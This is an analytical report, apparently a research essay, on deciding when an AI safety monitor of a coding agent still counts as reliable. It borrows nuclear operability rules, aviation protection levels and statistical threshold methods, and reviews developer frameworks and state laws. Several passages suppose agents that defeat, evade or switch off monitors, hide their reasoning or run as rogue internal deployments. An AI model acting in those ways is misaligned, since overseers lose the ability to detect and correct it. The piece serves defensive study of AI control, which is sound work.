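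The developer can use an as-found tolerance as well. A monitor that has caught 98.5% of test cases in the past should miss between one and eight of 260 new ones in about 96% of tests. Nine or ten misses would be within the operability limit but would call for an investigation. Zero misses would also call for an investigation, since a sudden perfect score may mean that the test cases have leaked into the monitor's training data.

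### Judgment and weak assumptions

The first number in this calculation may be the least certain. A reactor's analytical limit comes from calculations of how pressure and temperature develop in an accident, and few AI developers have anything comparable. If 20 of a company's daily runs are dangerous, a monitor that catches 90% of them misses two a day, and someone has to decide whether the remaining safeguards can handle those two.

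The allowance for easy test cases is also a judgment, because measuring it would require a collection of real dangers. The allowance for variation between test sets can be measured, but 0.02 may be far too small. In the AISI study, one monitor's miss rate varied by more than 20 percentage points between kinds of attack. If the developer raised this allowance to 0.10, the limit would be 103%, which no monitor can reach. Test results could not then support a claim of 90%, so the developer would have to test against the hardest attacks it can generate or rely less on the monitor.

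Past tests help to estimate drift only if there are many of them and they are large. Even without drift, the difference between the results of two 260-case tests would have a standard deviation of 0.017 by chance. A developer with ten past intervals has to multiply the observed standard deviation by 2.9 to cover 95% of future changes with 95% confidence. The drift allowance would then be about 0.05 for a monitor that had not drifted. Reusing the same cases would remove most of the chance variation, but it would also hide any change in the kinds of input the monitor receives in use.

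The formula also assumes that drift is random and independent of the other errors. AI monitors probably violate both assumptions. As users find new tasks and agents find new ways of working, a fixed monitor is more likely to get worse than better. Retraining the agent can weaken the monitor and make the test set less realistic at the same time. The limit depends heavily on how the developer treats this, even with the same four allowances:

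| Assumption | Operability limit | Misses allowed in 260 |
|---|---|---|
| The three random errors are independent | 96.1% | 10 |
| Drift and variation between test sets occur together | 97.4% | 6 |
| Drift always lowers the catch rate | 97.8% | 5 |
| All four errors count in full | 99.0% | 2 |

The third row seems the most defensible default. A developer who wants the more lenient limit in the first row should have evidence that the monitor's catch rate rises about as often as it falls. The NRC requires similar evidence for instruments.

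According to NRC's *Issue 3*, regular tests limit the drift of nuclear instruments by detecting and correcting it. For an AI monitor, this works only if the tests include the inputs that have changed. The TSTF draft exempts purely digital components from the as-found check because their results should not change from one test to the next. A monitor's software is also digital, and if nobody changes it, it should score stored transcripts nearly the same every time. Its drift comes from the inputs, so the developer needs fresh cases to detect it.

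A drift allowance does not cover sudden losses. An allowance of 0.03 may be reasonable for gradual changes in users' tasks, but a new version of the agent could lower the monitor's performance by 30 percentage points overnight. The list of events that void the test has to cover such cases.

### Protection levels in satellite navigation

The nuclear method sets a fixed limit in advance. In satellite navigation for aircraft, the receiver instead continually calculates an upper bound on its position error, called the *protection level*. It compares this bound with the *alert limit*, the largest error tolerable in the current stage of flight. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the service counts as unavailable for that stage, even if the actual error is small.

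An LPV-200 approach guides an aircraft down to 200 feet (61 meters) above the ground, where the pilot must see the runway to continue. Its alert limits are 40 meters horizontally and 35 meters vertically. The risk that the position error exceeds an alert limit without a warning within about six seconds must be no more than 2 in 10 million per approach.

For the vertical direction, the receiver estimates the standard deviation σ of its error from the positions of the satellites and from broadcast data about the quality of each signal. It combines the contributions of the satellites as the root of the sum of squares, then multiplies:

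vertical protection level = 5.33 × σ

In a normal distribution, errors beyond 5.33 standard deviations occur about once in ten million cases. If σ is 4 meters, the protection level is 21 meters and the approach can go ahead. If the receiver loses some satellites and σ rises to 7 meters, the protection level rises to 37 meters and the approach is unavailable. The displayed position may still be correct to within a meter, but the receiver cannot confirm it.

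A developer could calculate something similar for each condition in which an AI monitor works. The table shows the lowest catch rate that is consistent with the test results at 95% confidence, before any allowance for drift or easy test cases:

| Test results for the condition | Lower bound on the catch rate | Status if the analysis needs 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 124 cases, 2 missed | 95% | Available |
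| 29 cases, none missed | 90% | Barely available |
| 10 cases, none missed | 74% | Unavailable |

In the last row, the monitor is out of service despite a perfect record. Software could look up the bound for each run based on its language, length and tools, and send the run to a human reviewer if the bound is too low. The monitor could then stay in service for familiar work without anyone relying on it for unfamiliar work.

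The comparison with aviation has limits. Navigation providers have measured satellite errors for decades, and they deliberately broadcast σ values large enough for a normal curve to cover rare large errors. No developer has an error model as good for a monitor that reads text. Such a bound also covers only the differences the software can recognize, so it would not change if an agent's reasoning stopped reflecting its decisions.

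### Moving the alarm threshold

When a monitor's catch rate falls below the operability limit, lowering the alarm threshold is a tempting repair. A simple model shows how many false alarms it costs. Suppose the scores of harmless runs and those of harmful runs each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart. With the threshold *t* measured in standard deviations above the harmless average,

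catch rate = Φ(d − t) and false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. With d = 3, a threshold of 1.355 gives a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. If the input becomes less informative and the scores of harmful runs fall until d = 2.5, the catch rate drops to 87%. To restore it to 95%, the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.855, and the false alarm rate rises to 20%.

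The coding monitor needs a much larger separation, because its specification allows only 0.5% false alarms:

| Separation | Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | False alarms in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | Original | 95% | 9% | 1,750 |
| 2.50 | Unchanged | 87% | 9% | 1,750 |
| 2.50 | Lowered | 95% | 20% | 3,900 |
| 3.86 | Original | 90% | 0.5% | 100 |
| 3.36 | Unchanged | 78% | 0.5% | 100 |
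| 3.36 | Lowered | 90% | 1.9% | 380 |

Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, and it does not recover the lost information. For the coding monitor, it would restore the required catch rate but produce nearly four times the permitted number of false alarms, so the monitor would still not meet its specification.

The same loss of separation can also occur because the scores of harmless runs rise. With the threshold unchanged, the catch rate stays at 95% while the false alarm rate increases from 9% to 20%. A test that included only dangerous runs would not detect this. The developer might then raise the threshold to reduce the reviewers' work, which would lower the catch rate to 87%.

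Real scores are seldom normally distributed, especially at the extremes, which determine a 0.5% false alarm rate. The table can show roughly how the two rates trade off, but the developer has to measure both on known cases at the threshold it intends to use.

### Conformal risk control

In 2026, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues developed a more formal way of choosing the threshold. Their CRC Monitor, named after the statistical method conformal risk control, checks a language model's output as it is generated. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI, a separate model scores the text after every step, and the monitor stops the output as soon as one score falls below a threshold. Low scores indicate danger, so a higher threshold stops more outputs.

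To set the threshold, the researchers tried many values on labeled examples and recorded how often each one stopped a safe output. They added a small amount to each measured rate, because the rate on new data may be higher by chance, and chose the highest threshold whose adjusted rate was still below the user's limit. In the standard form of conformal risk control, the adjusted rate is

(k + 1) / (n + 1)

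where *k* is the number of false alarms among *n* harmless examples. For a limit of 0.5%, this requires at least 199 harmless examples, because even with no false alarms the adjusted rate would otherwise be above the limit.

The method counts false alarms per output, not per step, which matters for long outputs. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 22% of harmless 50-step outputs would trigger at least one.

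The guarantee holds even if the scores are not normally distributed or the scoring model is inaccurate, but it assumes that future outputs come from the same mix as the labeled examples. This stops being true when an input degrades. The guarantee is also weaker than the confidence levels used for surveillance tests because it limits only the average false alarm rate over many possible sets of examples, and the threshold from any one set may have a higher rate.

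The false alarm guarantee doesn't cover dangers that the monitor misses, so a developer can't tell from it how many the monitor will catch. With the false alarm limit set at 20%, the CRC Monitor caught almost 99.5% of harmful outputs in the FineHarm dataset, but only 32% of harmful conversations in Anthropic's Red Teaming data. A competing method, e-valuator, which considers the whole history of scores, caught 54% of those conversations. The CRC Monitor raised its alarms earlier, after about 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for e-valuator, which may matter if the harm comes early.

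A developer can reverse the method to limit misses. With 260 known dangerous cases and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss up to 25 of them, since 26/261 is just under 0.10. The 96% operability limit permits only ten misses because it also allows for drift, differences between test sets and easy test cases, all of which the conformal calculation assumes are absent.

### Lowering the threshold under drift

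If a developer knows that a monitor has become less reliable, sending more cases to human reviewers seems sensible. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, proved a theorem about when this is the best policy. In their model, each task arrives with a risk score *s*. A controller either leaves the task to the software or sends it to a queue for human review. The software's reliability switches at random between a normal state and one or more states of drift, in which the same score carries a higher expected cost of error. The best policy is to send a task to a reviewer when

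c(s, θ) ≥ r + w(q, θ)

Here *c* is the expected cost of leaving the task to the software in reliability state θ, *r* is the cost of a review, and *w* is the cost of the delay from adding a task to a queue of *q* tasks.

Drift affects both sides of this inequality. It makes errors more harmful, which favors a lower threshold. But it also means more tasks will soon need review, which makes each reviewer's time more valuable and favors a higher threshold. Under the theorem, the threshold should fall, or at least not rise, if the first effect is at least as large as the second. Wang and Rachev assume this condition rather than derive it. They consider it typical of fields such as fraud detection and health care, where a missed danger does far more harm than a delay.

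The costs in their simulation illustrate the condition. An error costs 50s² in the normal state and 100s² under drift, and a review costs 2. If the delay cost is 6 in both states, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.28 when drift begins. If drift also raises the delay cost to 14, the threshold stays at 0.40, and above 14 it should rise.

The condition as written is very demanding because it must hold for every possible score. In the simulation, drift adds no cost to a task with a score of zero, so the condition would hold only if drift never made reviewers' time more valuable. The simulated threshold did fall under drift, but the theorem does not strictly cover the case Wang and Rachev use to illustrate it.

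They compared three policies in the simulation:

| Policy | Average cost | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 40.85% |
| Threshold adjusted to the queue only | 27.00 | 4.65% |
| Threshold adjusted to the queue and to drift | 26.05 | 2.54% |

Most of the cost reduction came from adjusting to the queue. Also adjusting to drift lowered the cost by only another 4%, but it nearly halved the rate of severe errors. These figures warrant some caution because the paper gives the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 tasks per minute, while five reviewers at 1.2 tasks each can handle only 6.

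The model assumes that the controller always has access to the current reliability state. This assumption matters most for silent degradation, because an operator usually learns of a silent loss only from a test or a drift alarm, and the policy can't respond before then. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that a higher score always means a higher risk, even under drift. The assumption about scores is false for a monitor that can no longer distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

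For each reliability state, Wang and Rachev also calculate the smallest review load that keeps the risk acceptable. They prove that if the long-run average of these loads exceeds the reviewers' capacity, no threshold can both keep the risk acceptable and stop the queue from growing without limit.

Even when the average load is below capacity, a large backlog can build up if the degradation lasts. Suppose reviewers can handle six tasks a minute, and safety requires four reviews a minute normally and nine under drift. If drift occurs 20% of the time, the average load is five reviews a minute, so the queue is stable in the long run. In the simulation, drift lasted only five minutes on average, so a backlog would have little time to build up. But if a retrained agent degrades the monitor and the repair takes a week, the queue grows by three tasks a minute, or 4,320 a day, until the repair is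 done.

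## Deciding whether the monitor is operable

Suppose a chart shows a drop in agreement between two monitors of a coding agent. Nobody knows whether either monitor has degraded, but someone must decide the same day whether the company can keep relying on them. US nuclear plants routinely make decisions like this. Their procedure specifies who decides, how quickly, and what to assume while the evidence is incomplete.

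The NRC describes the procedure for its inspectors in Inspection Manual Chapter 0326. The 2019 version was still current in the agency's contents list of August 28 (NRC, 2026).

### The senior operator's decision

The decision belongs to a senior reactor operator on the shift that is running the plant, who holds a personal license from the NRC. Engineers may investigate the problem and write the evaluation, but the senior operator has to approve it and, in the NRC's phrase, "makes the call". The procedure has four steps:

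1. An alarm, a log reading, a test or a report from another plant reveals a problem with a piece of equipment.
2. The senior operator judges whether the problem has a substantive effect on the equipment's safety function. If it doesn't, the equipment stays operable and the plant deals with the problem through its ordinary repair program.
3. If it does, the plant needs further grounds for relying on the equipment. It gathers evidence from analysis, tests, past events or engineering judgment.
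4. If the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the equipment can do its job, it stays operable. Otherwise the senior operator declares it inoperable, and the required actions begin.

Two rules for gathering evidence would also work well for AI. Evaluators must assume that the accident the equipment guards against happens, so they can't argue that a faulty transmitter is acceptable because accidents are rare. Under the same rule, an AI developer could not defend a weak monitor by pointing out that the monitored agent has behaved well so far. Evaluators should also consider whether similar equipment has the same problem. At Millstone, this happened only after the fifth failure.

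Under the chapter, the operator should assess a problem "without undue delay", with no deadline in hours. The operator may decide on limited information if it is enough for reasonable assurance. If facts that could change the answer are missing, the plant should collect them and decide promptly. If new information contradicts a finding that equipment is operable, the plant should declare the equipment inoperable.

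The equipment remains either operable or inoperable throughout the investigation. An earlier version of the guidance, NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Resolution of Degraded or Nonconforming Conditions* (2008), prohibits a plant from presuming that equipment is operable solely because it expects a future analysis to show this. The plant needs reasonable grounds for relying on the equipment in the meantime.

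### What defeats the presumption

The second step rests on the *presumption of operability*. Once a senior operator has declared equipment operable, the plant may assume that it remains so until there is information to the contrary. The presumption ends when a problem has a more than trivial effect on the safety function, or would be expected to have one during an accident. The equipment may still be operable at that point, but the plant has to show why. A question, a concern or a fault alone does not end the presumption.

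This is more lenient than the 2008 guidance, under which a plant had to start a determination whenever a degraded condition called operability into question. Under the current chapter, the senior operator first judges whether the effect is substantive, and the plant might not formally record the reasons for that judgment. The NRC therefore tells inspectors to ask for the reasons if they are unclear. A developer that copies the procedure should require a written reason at this step, because this is where someone who wants to keep a monitor in service can most easily dismiss a warning.

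The presumption also applies when an inspector disagrees. To challenge a determination, an inspector needs credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the operator considered. In the NRC's example, an emergency generator has a warm bearing during a test, and the senior operator sees no reason to doubt the generator. The inspector might find that the temperature has been rising from test to test, or that the manufacturer sets a limit below the alarm setting. Either finding would require the plant to reassess the generator. If they still disagree, the inspector raises the issue with the plant's management and with NRC superiors.

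A worsening trend can defeat the presumption even if the monitor has passed every test. The 2008 guidance calls for an evaluation when results are getting worse and the equipment might not meet its criteria at the next test. Suppose the coding monitor is allowed to miss at most ten of 260 known dangerous runs, and it misses three, then six, then nine in successive tests. It has passed all three tests, but another increase of the same size would bring it to twelve misses. Part of the increase could be chance, so the developer should find out whether the decline is real before the next scheduled test.

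### Failed tests and missed tests

Equipment that fails a required surveillance test is inoperable, and no operability determination is needed. The NRC puts a failed test in the same category as a loss of power.

This rule prevents an argument that could otherwise last for days. Suppose the coding monitor misses 12 of 260 cases, a score of 95.4%. Its managers could correctly point out that this score was adequate on the day of the test and fell short only because of the margin added for drift, but they should have raised any objection to that margin before the test.

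Repeating the test until the monitor passes does not show that it is operable either. The NRC does not accept repeated tests as proof of operability unless the plant has found the cause of the failure or corrected it. Repetition also makes it more likely that an inadequate monitor will pass by chance. A monitor that catches exactly 90% of dangerous runs has a 5% chance of passing a test designed to rule out such a monitor, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five tests.

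Some of the misses may be mislabeled cases, so reviewers should check the labels before the result becomes final, using rules and a deadline set in advance. If they have not agreed by the deadline, the failure should count.

The NRC treats missed tests more leniently. The current chapter refers inspectors to a rule in the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*. A plant that discovers an overdue test may delay declaring the equipment inoperable for up to 24 hours or the length of the normal test interval, whichever is longer, to perform the test. If the delay exceeds 24 hours, the plant must evaluate and manage the risk. The NRC reasons that an overdue test will most probably show that the equipment works. In certain circumstances, plants that have adopted a later amendment may also use this delay for a test they have never performed.

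The same grace period would be too long for most AI monitors. If a monitor loses function once per 500 days on average, the chance that it has failed since its last test is 1.4% after one week and 2.8% after two, so an extra week may be tolerable. But 300 trouble-free days only rule out rates higher than one loss per 100 days, and at that rate the chance rises from 7% after one week to 13% after two. A grace period of one day would allow time to fix a broken test server without adding much risk.

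A new version of the agent should get no grace period at all, because it voids the monitor's last test.

### The case for presuming that a monitor works

No plant can test everything continuously, so between tests it has to make assumptions about whether its equipment works. Some tests also disable the equipment, and the plant must count that equipment as inoperable until it is back in service. Testing an AI monitor usually takes computing time and the work of writing new test cases, but a developer that retested after every vague concern could spend more effort on testing the monitor than on investigating its alarms.

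Taking a monitor out of service can also be dangerous. The company may have to pause agents that are repairing security flaws, or send thousands of transcripts to reviewers who have time to read only a few hundred.

The presumption probably also makes people more willing to report doubts, because a question alone does not change the equipment's status. If every reported doubt stopped the work, an engineer with a slight suspicion might keep quiet.

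### The case for presuming that it does not

Under the opposite presumption, a monitor counts as unavailable until someone has shown that it works under present conditions. In satellite navigation, for example, a receiver treats the service as unavailable if it can't confirm a small enough error bound. Nuclear plants apply the same principle when they require a test after a repair or modification before equipment counts as operable.

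A monitor whose inputs degrade silently may show no sign of failure. An absence of warning signs is therefore reassuring only if a failure would probably have caused some. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a retrained agent has defeated its monitor. If 95% of such failures would cause a visible symptom within a day, a day without symptoms reduces that chance to 0.6%. If only 20% would, it reduces the chance only to 8%.

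The NRC recognizes this problem in its guidance on hidden faults. If a part might have failed where nobody can see it, a plant may look for indirect effects. If there are none to look for, the plant may compare the equipment's running time, maintenance and failure history with those of similar units elsewhere. Such comparisons work for pressure transmitters because plants have used thousands of them. But a developer may have only one monitor of its kind, watching an agent that nobody has used before, and so have no similar units to compare it with.

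The state of the field also favors the opposite presumption. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening faster than expected. If the conditions a monitor depends on are known to be getting worse, it is hard to justify presuming that the monitor still works as it did last month.

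### Choosing between them

Which presumption is better depends on how likely a hidden loss is and on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the monitor has lost its function, *R* the daily cost of relying on a monitor that doesn't work, and *O* the daily cost of taking a working monitor out of service. It is reasonable to keep relying on the monitor while

p × R < (1 − p) × O, or p < O / (O + R)

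If relying on a broken monitor costs 20 times as much as a needless outage, the limit for *p* is 1/21, or 4.8%. If losses occur at random and the last test revealed any earlier loss, *p* grows with the time since that test. The table shows how long it takes to reach the limit:

| Average time between losses | R is 5 times O | R is 20 times O | R is 100 times O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 55 years | 15 years | 3 years |
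| 500 days | 91 days | 24 days | 5 days |
| 100 days | 18 days | 5 days | 1 day |

**Service record.** The 300-year row roughly matches the rate of known oil leaks across all the Rosemount transmitters. At that rate, a plant that tests every two years can safely presume that a transmitter works. But an average over thousands of units can be badly wrong for a few of them. At Millstone, five of twelve flow transmitters failed in one operating cycle. A new AI monitor is closer to the bottom row until it has a service history.

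**Frequent change.** A change can push *p* above the limit immediately. If one retraining in ten defeats the monitor, *p* is 10% as soon as the new agent starts work, which exceeds the limits in the last two columns (4.8% and 1%). In both cases, the developer should test the monitor before the new agent starts. A company that retrains its agent every two weeks would then rely mainly on these tests and would need the presumption only between them.

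An operator that earns money by continuing tends to overestimate *O* and underestimate *R*. Suppose the true ratio *R*/*O* is 20 but the company believes it is 5. With one loss per 500 days, it would rely on the monitor for 91 days after a test instead of 24. This can happen even in good faith, because both costs are hard to estimate and the company pays for every outage, while other people may bear much of the harm from a missed danger.

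Nuclear plant owners have this conflict of interest too, since a shutdown costs them a great deal. The presumption is more acceptable there because the person who decides holds a personal license, inspectors review the decision, and a regulator can enforce the rules. Where those checks are missing, the party that wants to continue should bear the burden of proof.

A workable rule for AI monitors combines the two presumptions. A monitor that has passed its test counts as operable until a fixed expiry date or the first event that voids the test, whichever comes first. After that it counts as inoperable until it passes again. The developer can start with a short expiry period and extend it as the monitor builds a record. Warning signs can end the presumption of operability early, but a lack of them is never a reason to extend it.

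On the Tuesday morning in the example, the engineer on duty first checks whether anyone has changed the agent or the monitors since their last tests. If so, the monitor is already inoperable. If not, the signal raises doubt but isn't a failed test, so the engineer gets a fixed time, perhaps four hours, to find an explanation or run the known cases. A holiday, for example, could be enough of an explanation if there is evidence that the tasks were unusual that day. If the time runs out without a good explanation or a passed test, the engineer declares the monitor inoperable.

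### What Google DeepMind's framework requires

The developer decides whether an AI monitor is operable, and is bound mostly by its own published policy. Google DeepMind came closest of any company to writing down when a monitor stops counting as a safeguard.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to understand its situation and get around oversight. A model reached Level 1 when the company could no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. For this level, the framework suggested an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. A model reached Level 2 when the company could not detect or rule out this danger even with the monitor in place.

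At Level 2, monitoring a model's reasoning was thus no longer enough. A model reached this level if Google DeepMind could not rule out the danger, which put the burden of proof on the company. But Google DeepMind called this part of the framework "illustrative only", gave no test for deciding whether a model had reached Level 2, and left the response to future research.

Google DeepMind removed Level 2 in April 2026. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single level for "stealth and situational awareness", defined almost as the old Level 1 was. The company periodically assesses the remaining risk from a model that reaches this level. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, and it again gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example. The current framework sets no level at which such a monitor stops counting as a safeguard.

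A monitor's reliability could matter at some points in Google DeepMind's risk assessment. Assessors may consider how effective the safeguards are and how likely a model is to get around them or switch them off. An "appropriate governance function" inside the company then decides whether the risk is acceptable before any external release or high-risk internal use. Google DeepMind may revise the assessment if monitoring after release produces new information.

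These are weaker than an operability rule. The framework sets no minimum catch rate and no deadline for reconsidering a monitor whose performance drops. It requires a safety case only for models at the "critical" levels, and the company's stated aim of informing governments about unmitigated risks also covers only those levels. The level for stealth is a lower, "tracked" one, so the ability to evade monitors triggers a less demanding review than, for example, the ability to speed up AI research substantially.

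Restoring Level 2 would help, but a capability level could not replace an operability limit. A monitor can fail because a log drops commands or users switch to another language, even if the agent's abilities stay the same. A model might also become much better at hiding its reasoning without yet defeating a particular monitor. A capability level is more useful as a trigger for retesting the monitor, and the test result can then determine the monitor's status.

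### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers: probes that read a model's activations, a model that reviews its behavior, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitors. These tests could supply the measurements for an operability rule, but the rule must also state how poor a result would lead OpenAI to stop relying on a layer.

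Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's safeguards would be "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It rates mitigation only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior in all contexts. The report also covers tests and limitations of the company's internal monitoring.

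Words like these express uncertainty honestly, but they are hard to use as limits. If a monitor's catch rate fell from 95% to 85%, reasonable people could disagree about whether mitigation was still "likely". An indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires would solve this by setting a measured value below which Anthropic would have to withdraw the claim.

Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the risk assessment, and its report includes that review. Such a review may find errors, but it can't be an independent judgment of monitors that watch Claude models.

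### What state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law leaves the methods and thresholds to the developer and sets no level at which a monitor becomes unreliable. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so it could make an operability limit legally binding on itself by putting the limit in the framework, though the law gives developers little reason to do this because a vague framework is harder to violate.

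New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. A duty to report incidents mostly applies after something has gone wrong, so it comes too late to serve as an operability limit.

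The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company tests its monitors on schedule and acts on the results, but can hold the company to an operability limit only if one exists. Yearly audits are also too infrequent to show whether a monitor works today.

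### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside two of the leading developers, where they could serve as more independent judges. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

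OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo has proposed what such evaluators should examine. Besides coverage, monika_j and Hobbhahn's list of six claims includes the claims that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment (an AI system operating inside the company outside its developer's control) and that the monitors can be trusted. The proposal sets aside sandboxes and other barriers and focuses on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately.

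Besides seeing the monitor's design, an evaluator judging operability would need the specification and its limits, results from known cases that the developer did not choose, and prompt notice of every change that voids a test. If the agreed scope leaves out any of these, a favorable verdict could mean very little. For example, if evaluators don't hear about a retrained agent until a week later, they may spend that week vouching for a monitor that nobody has tested on that agent.

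Limits on publication matter more here than in most research, because a finding that a monitor is inoperable is about whether it works now, and a delay of several weeks could make the finding useless to anyone outside the company. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help attackers and might end up in the training data of later models. The evaluators could immediately publish the monitor's status and the date of its last passed test, and withhold the details until the developer has repaired the fault.

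The announced terms cover access and publication, not the power to take a monitor out of service. NRC inspectors don't have that power either, since the decision belongs to the plant's senior operator. But an inspector who disagrees can turn to an agency with legal authority over the plant, while METR or Apollo can only try to persuade the company or publish.

A developer could give the evaluators a stronger role without handing over daily operations. The engineer on duty could declare a monitor inoperable at any hour without a manager's approval, but an embedded evaluator would have to agree before the monitor returned to service. This independent signature would be most valuable when an outage is holding up work, because commercial pressure is strongest then.

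## What must happen once a monitor is inoperable

When the engineer on duty declares the coding monitor inoperable, the company's agents may be in the middle of thousands of tasks. Without a plan, the easiest course is to let them continue while someone repairs the monitor. An operability rule therefore specifies, for each way a monitor can fail, what the operators must do (the required action) and by when (the completion time).

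### Required actions and completion times

The model rules for US reactors list these in tables. One entry covers the source-range detectors, which count neutrons when a reactor is shut down or just starting up, and which can trigger a shutdown if the count rises too far. The reactor has two such channels:

| Reactor state | Channels inoperable | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
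| Starting up, at very low power | One | Stop all changes that speed up the chain reaction, such as withdrawing control rods | Immediately |
| Shut down, but able to withdraw control rods | One | Repair the channel | 48 hours |
| The same, with the repair overdue | One | Insert all rods fully and make it impossible to withdraw them | One more hour |
| Either state | Both | Open the breakers that power the rod drives, so that the rods drop | Immediately |

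The plant can comply without repairing the detector by making it impossible to withdraw the rods. It then no longer needs the detector to guard against a withdrawal. Similarly, an AI developer can take away an agent's access keys instead of repairing the monitor, because an agent without keys can't copy one out of the network.

Under NRC rules, the completion time starts when the senior operator determines that the plant doesn't meet a requirement. A second failure of the same kind does not normally start a new period. Suppose a developer copies this rule and allows 72 hours to restore any failed monitor. Monitor A fails at hour 0, monitor B fails at hour 60, and A returns to service at hour 70. The developer has until hour 96 to restore B, because the rule allows at most 24 hours beyond the original deadline. A new 72-hour period would have lasted until hour 132. Without the cap, monitors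 that failed in turn could leave the group one monitor short for weeks.

An airline's minimum equipment list sets out what may be broken when an aircraft takes off. The US Federal Aviation Administration sorts the items into four repair categories. Category A items have individual deadlines. Airlines must repair category B items within 3 days, C within 10 and D within 120, not counting the day the fault was recorded. An entry can also restrict how the aircraft flies until the repair. An airliner with a failed weather radar, for example, may have to avoid routes where thunderstorms are forecast. Any equipment that is needed for safe flight but isn't on the list must be working before departure.

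Both systems count the completion time from when someone discovers the fault, so neither limits how long a silent fault lasts before that. If a developer tests a monitor every 30 days and allows 3 days for the required action, a silent fault lasts 18 days on average. Halving the completion time would reduce this to 16.5 days, but halving the test interval would reduce it to 10.5.

### Alarm or bypass

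Many reactor trip channels vote in groups. When a channel fails, the plant typically has 72 hours to put it in trip, which makes it a permanent vote for shutdown. The alternative is to bypass the channel, which removes its vote. The choice between trip and bypass also matters in a group of four AI monitors.

Suppose each monitor misses 5% of dangerous runs, the monitors miss independently, and two must agree before the system stops a run. The group misses a dangerous run if none of the monitors flags it or only one does:

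0.05⁴ + 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ = 0.048%

If one of the four monitors fails silently, two of the other three must raise an alarm, and the miss rate rises to 0.05³ + 3 × 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.73%, 15 times the rate with all four working. If the operators know about the fault and set the failed monitor to "alarm", only one of the other three needs to raise an alarm. The group then misses a run only when all three working monitors miss it, so the miss rate is 0.05³ = 0.013%.

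Setting the monitor to alarm causes more needless stops. The table assumes that each working monitor flags 1% of harmless runs, and that 20 of the company's 20,000 daily runs are dangerous:

| State of the fourth monitor | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs stopped | One missed danger every | Needless stops a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.048% | 0.06% | 104 days | 12 |
| Silently dead | 0.73% | 0.03% | 7 days | 6 |
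| Known dead, set to alarm | 0.013% | 3% | 400 days | 593 |
| Known dead, bypassed | 0.73% | 0.03% | 7 days | 6 |

A silent failure halves the number of needless stops, so users may think the system has improved. Bypassing the monitor gives the same rates as leaving the failure undetected, but the operators know about the loss and have a deadline.

Compared with a bypass, the alarm setting causes about 4,100 needless stops for each missed danger it prevents. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to clear each stop, that is nearly 700 hours of work. The work may be worthwhile if a missed danger could expose every customer's data, but probably not if the harm would be easy to undo.

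A bypass is easier to justify if it lasts only a few hours. An older plant specification published by the NRC allows a channel to be inoperable for up to four hours during a required test without putting its trip system in the tripped condition. In the AI example, a four-hour bypass carries as much risk of missing a danger as two and a half days with all four monitors working.

The two settings also differ if a second monitor then fails silently. The group would miss 0.25% of dangerous runs with the first monitor set to alarm, but almost 10% with it bypassed, because both remaining monitors would then have to raise an alarm.

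Real groups miss more dangerous runs than these figures suggest, because monitors share weaknesses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant parts may depend on the same software, calibration or power supply. If all four monitors miss the same 1% of dangerous runs, the group misses at least 1%, about 20 times the figure for independent monitors.

### Graded actions for an AI operator

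A company with only one monitor has no other votes to rely on. It can still choose among several responses, from extra checks to a complete stop:

| Action | Main cost | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Reviewers' time and delay for users | The affected runs are few, and a person can recognize the danger in time |
| Fewer permissions | Tasks that need the removed access have to wait | The harm requires a particular permission |
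| A slower or older model | Later or poorer results | The monitor has a valid passed test with that model |
| Suspending the riskiest work | Delay to that work | The remaining work can't cause serious harm, even without a monitor |
| Full stop | All the work, including any that protects people | No smaller step is enough, and stopping is itself safe |

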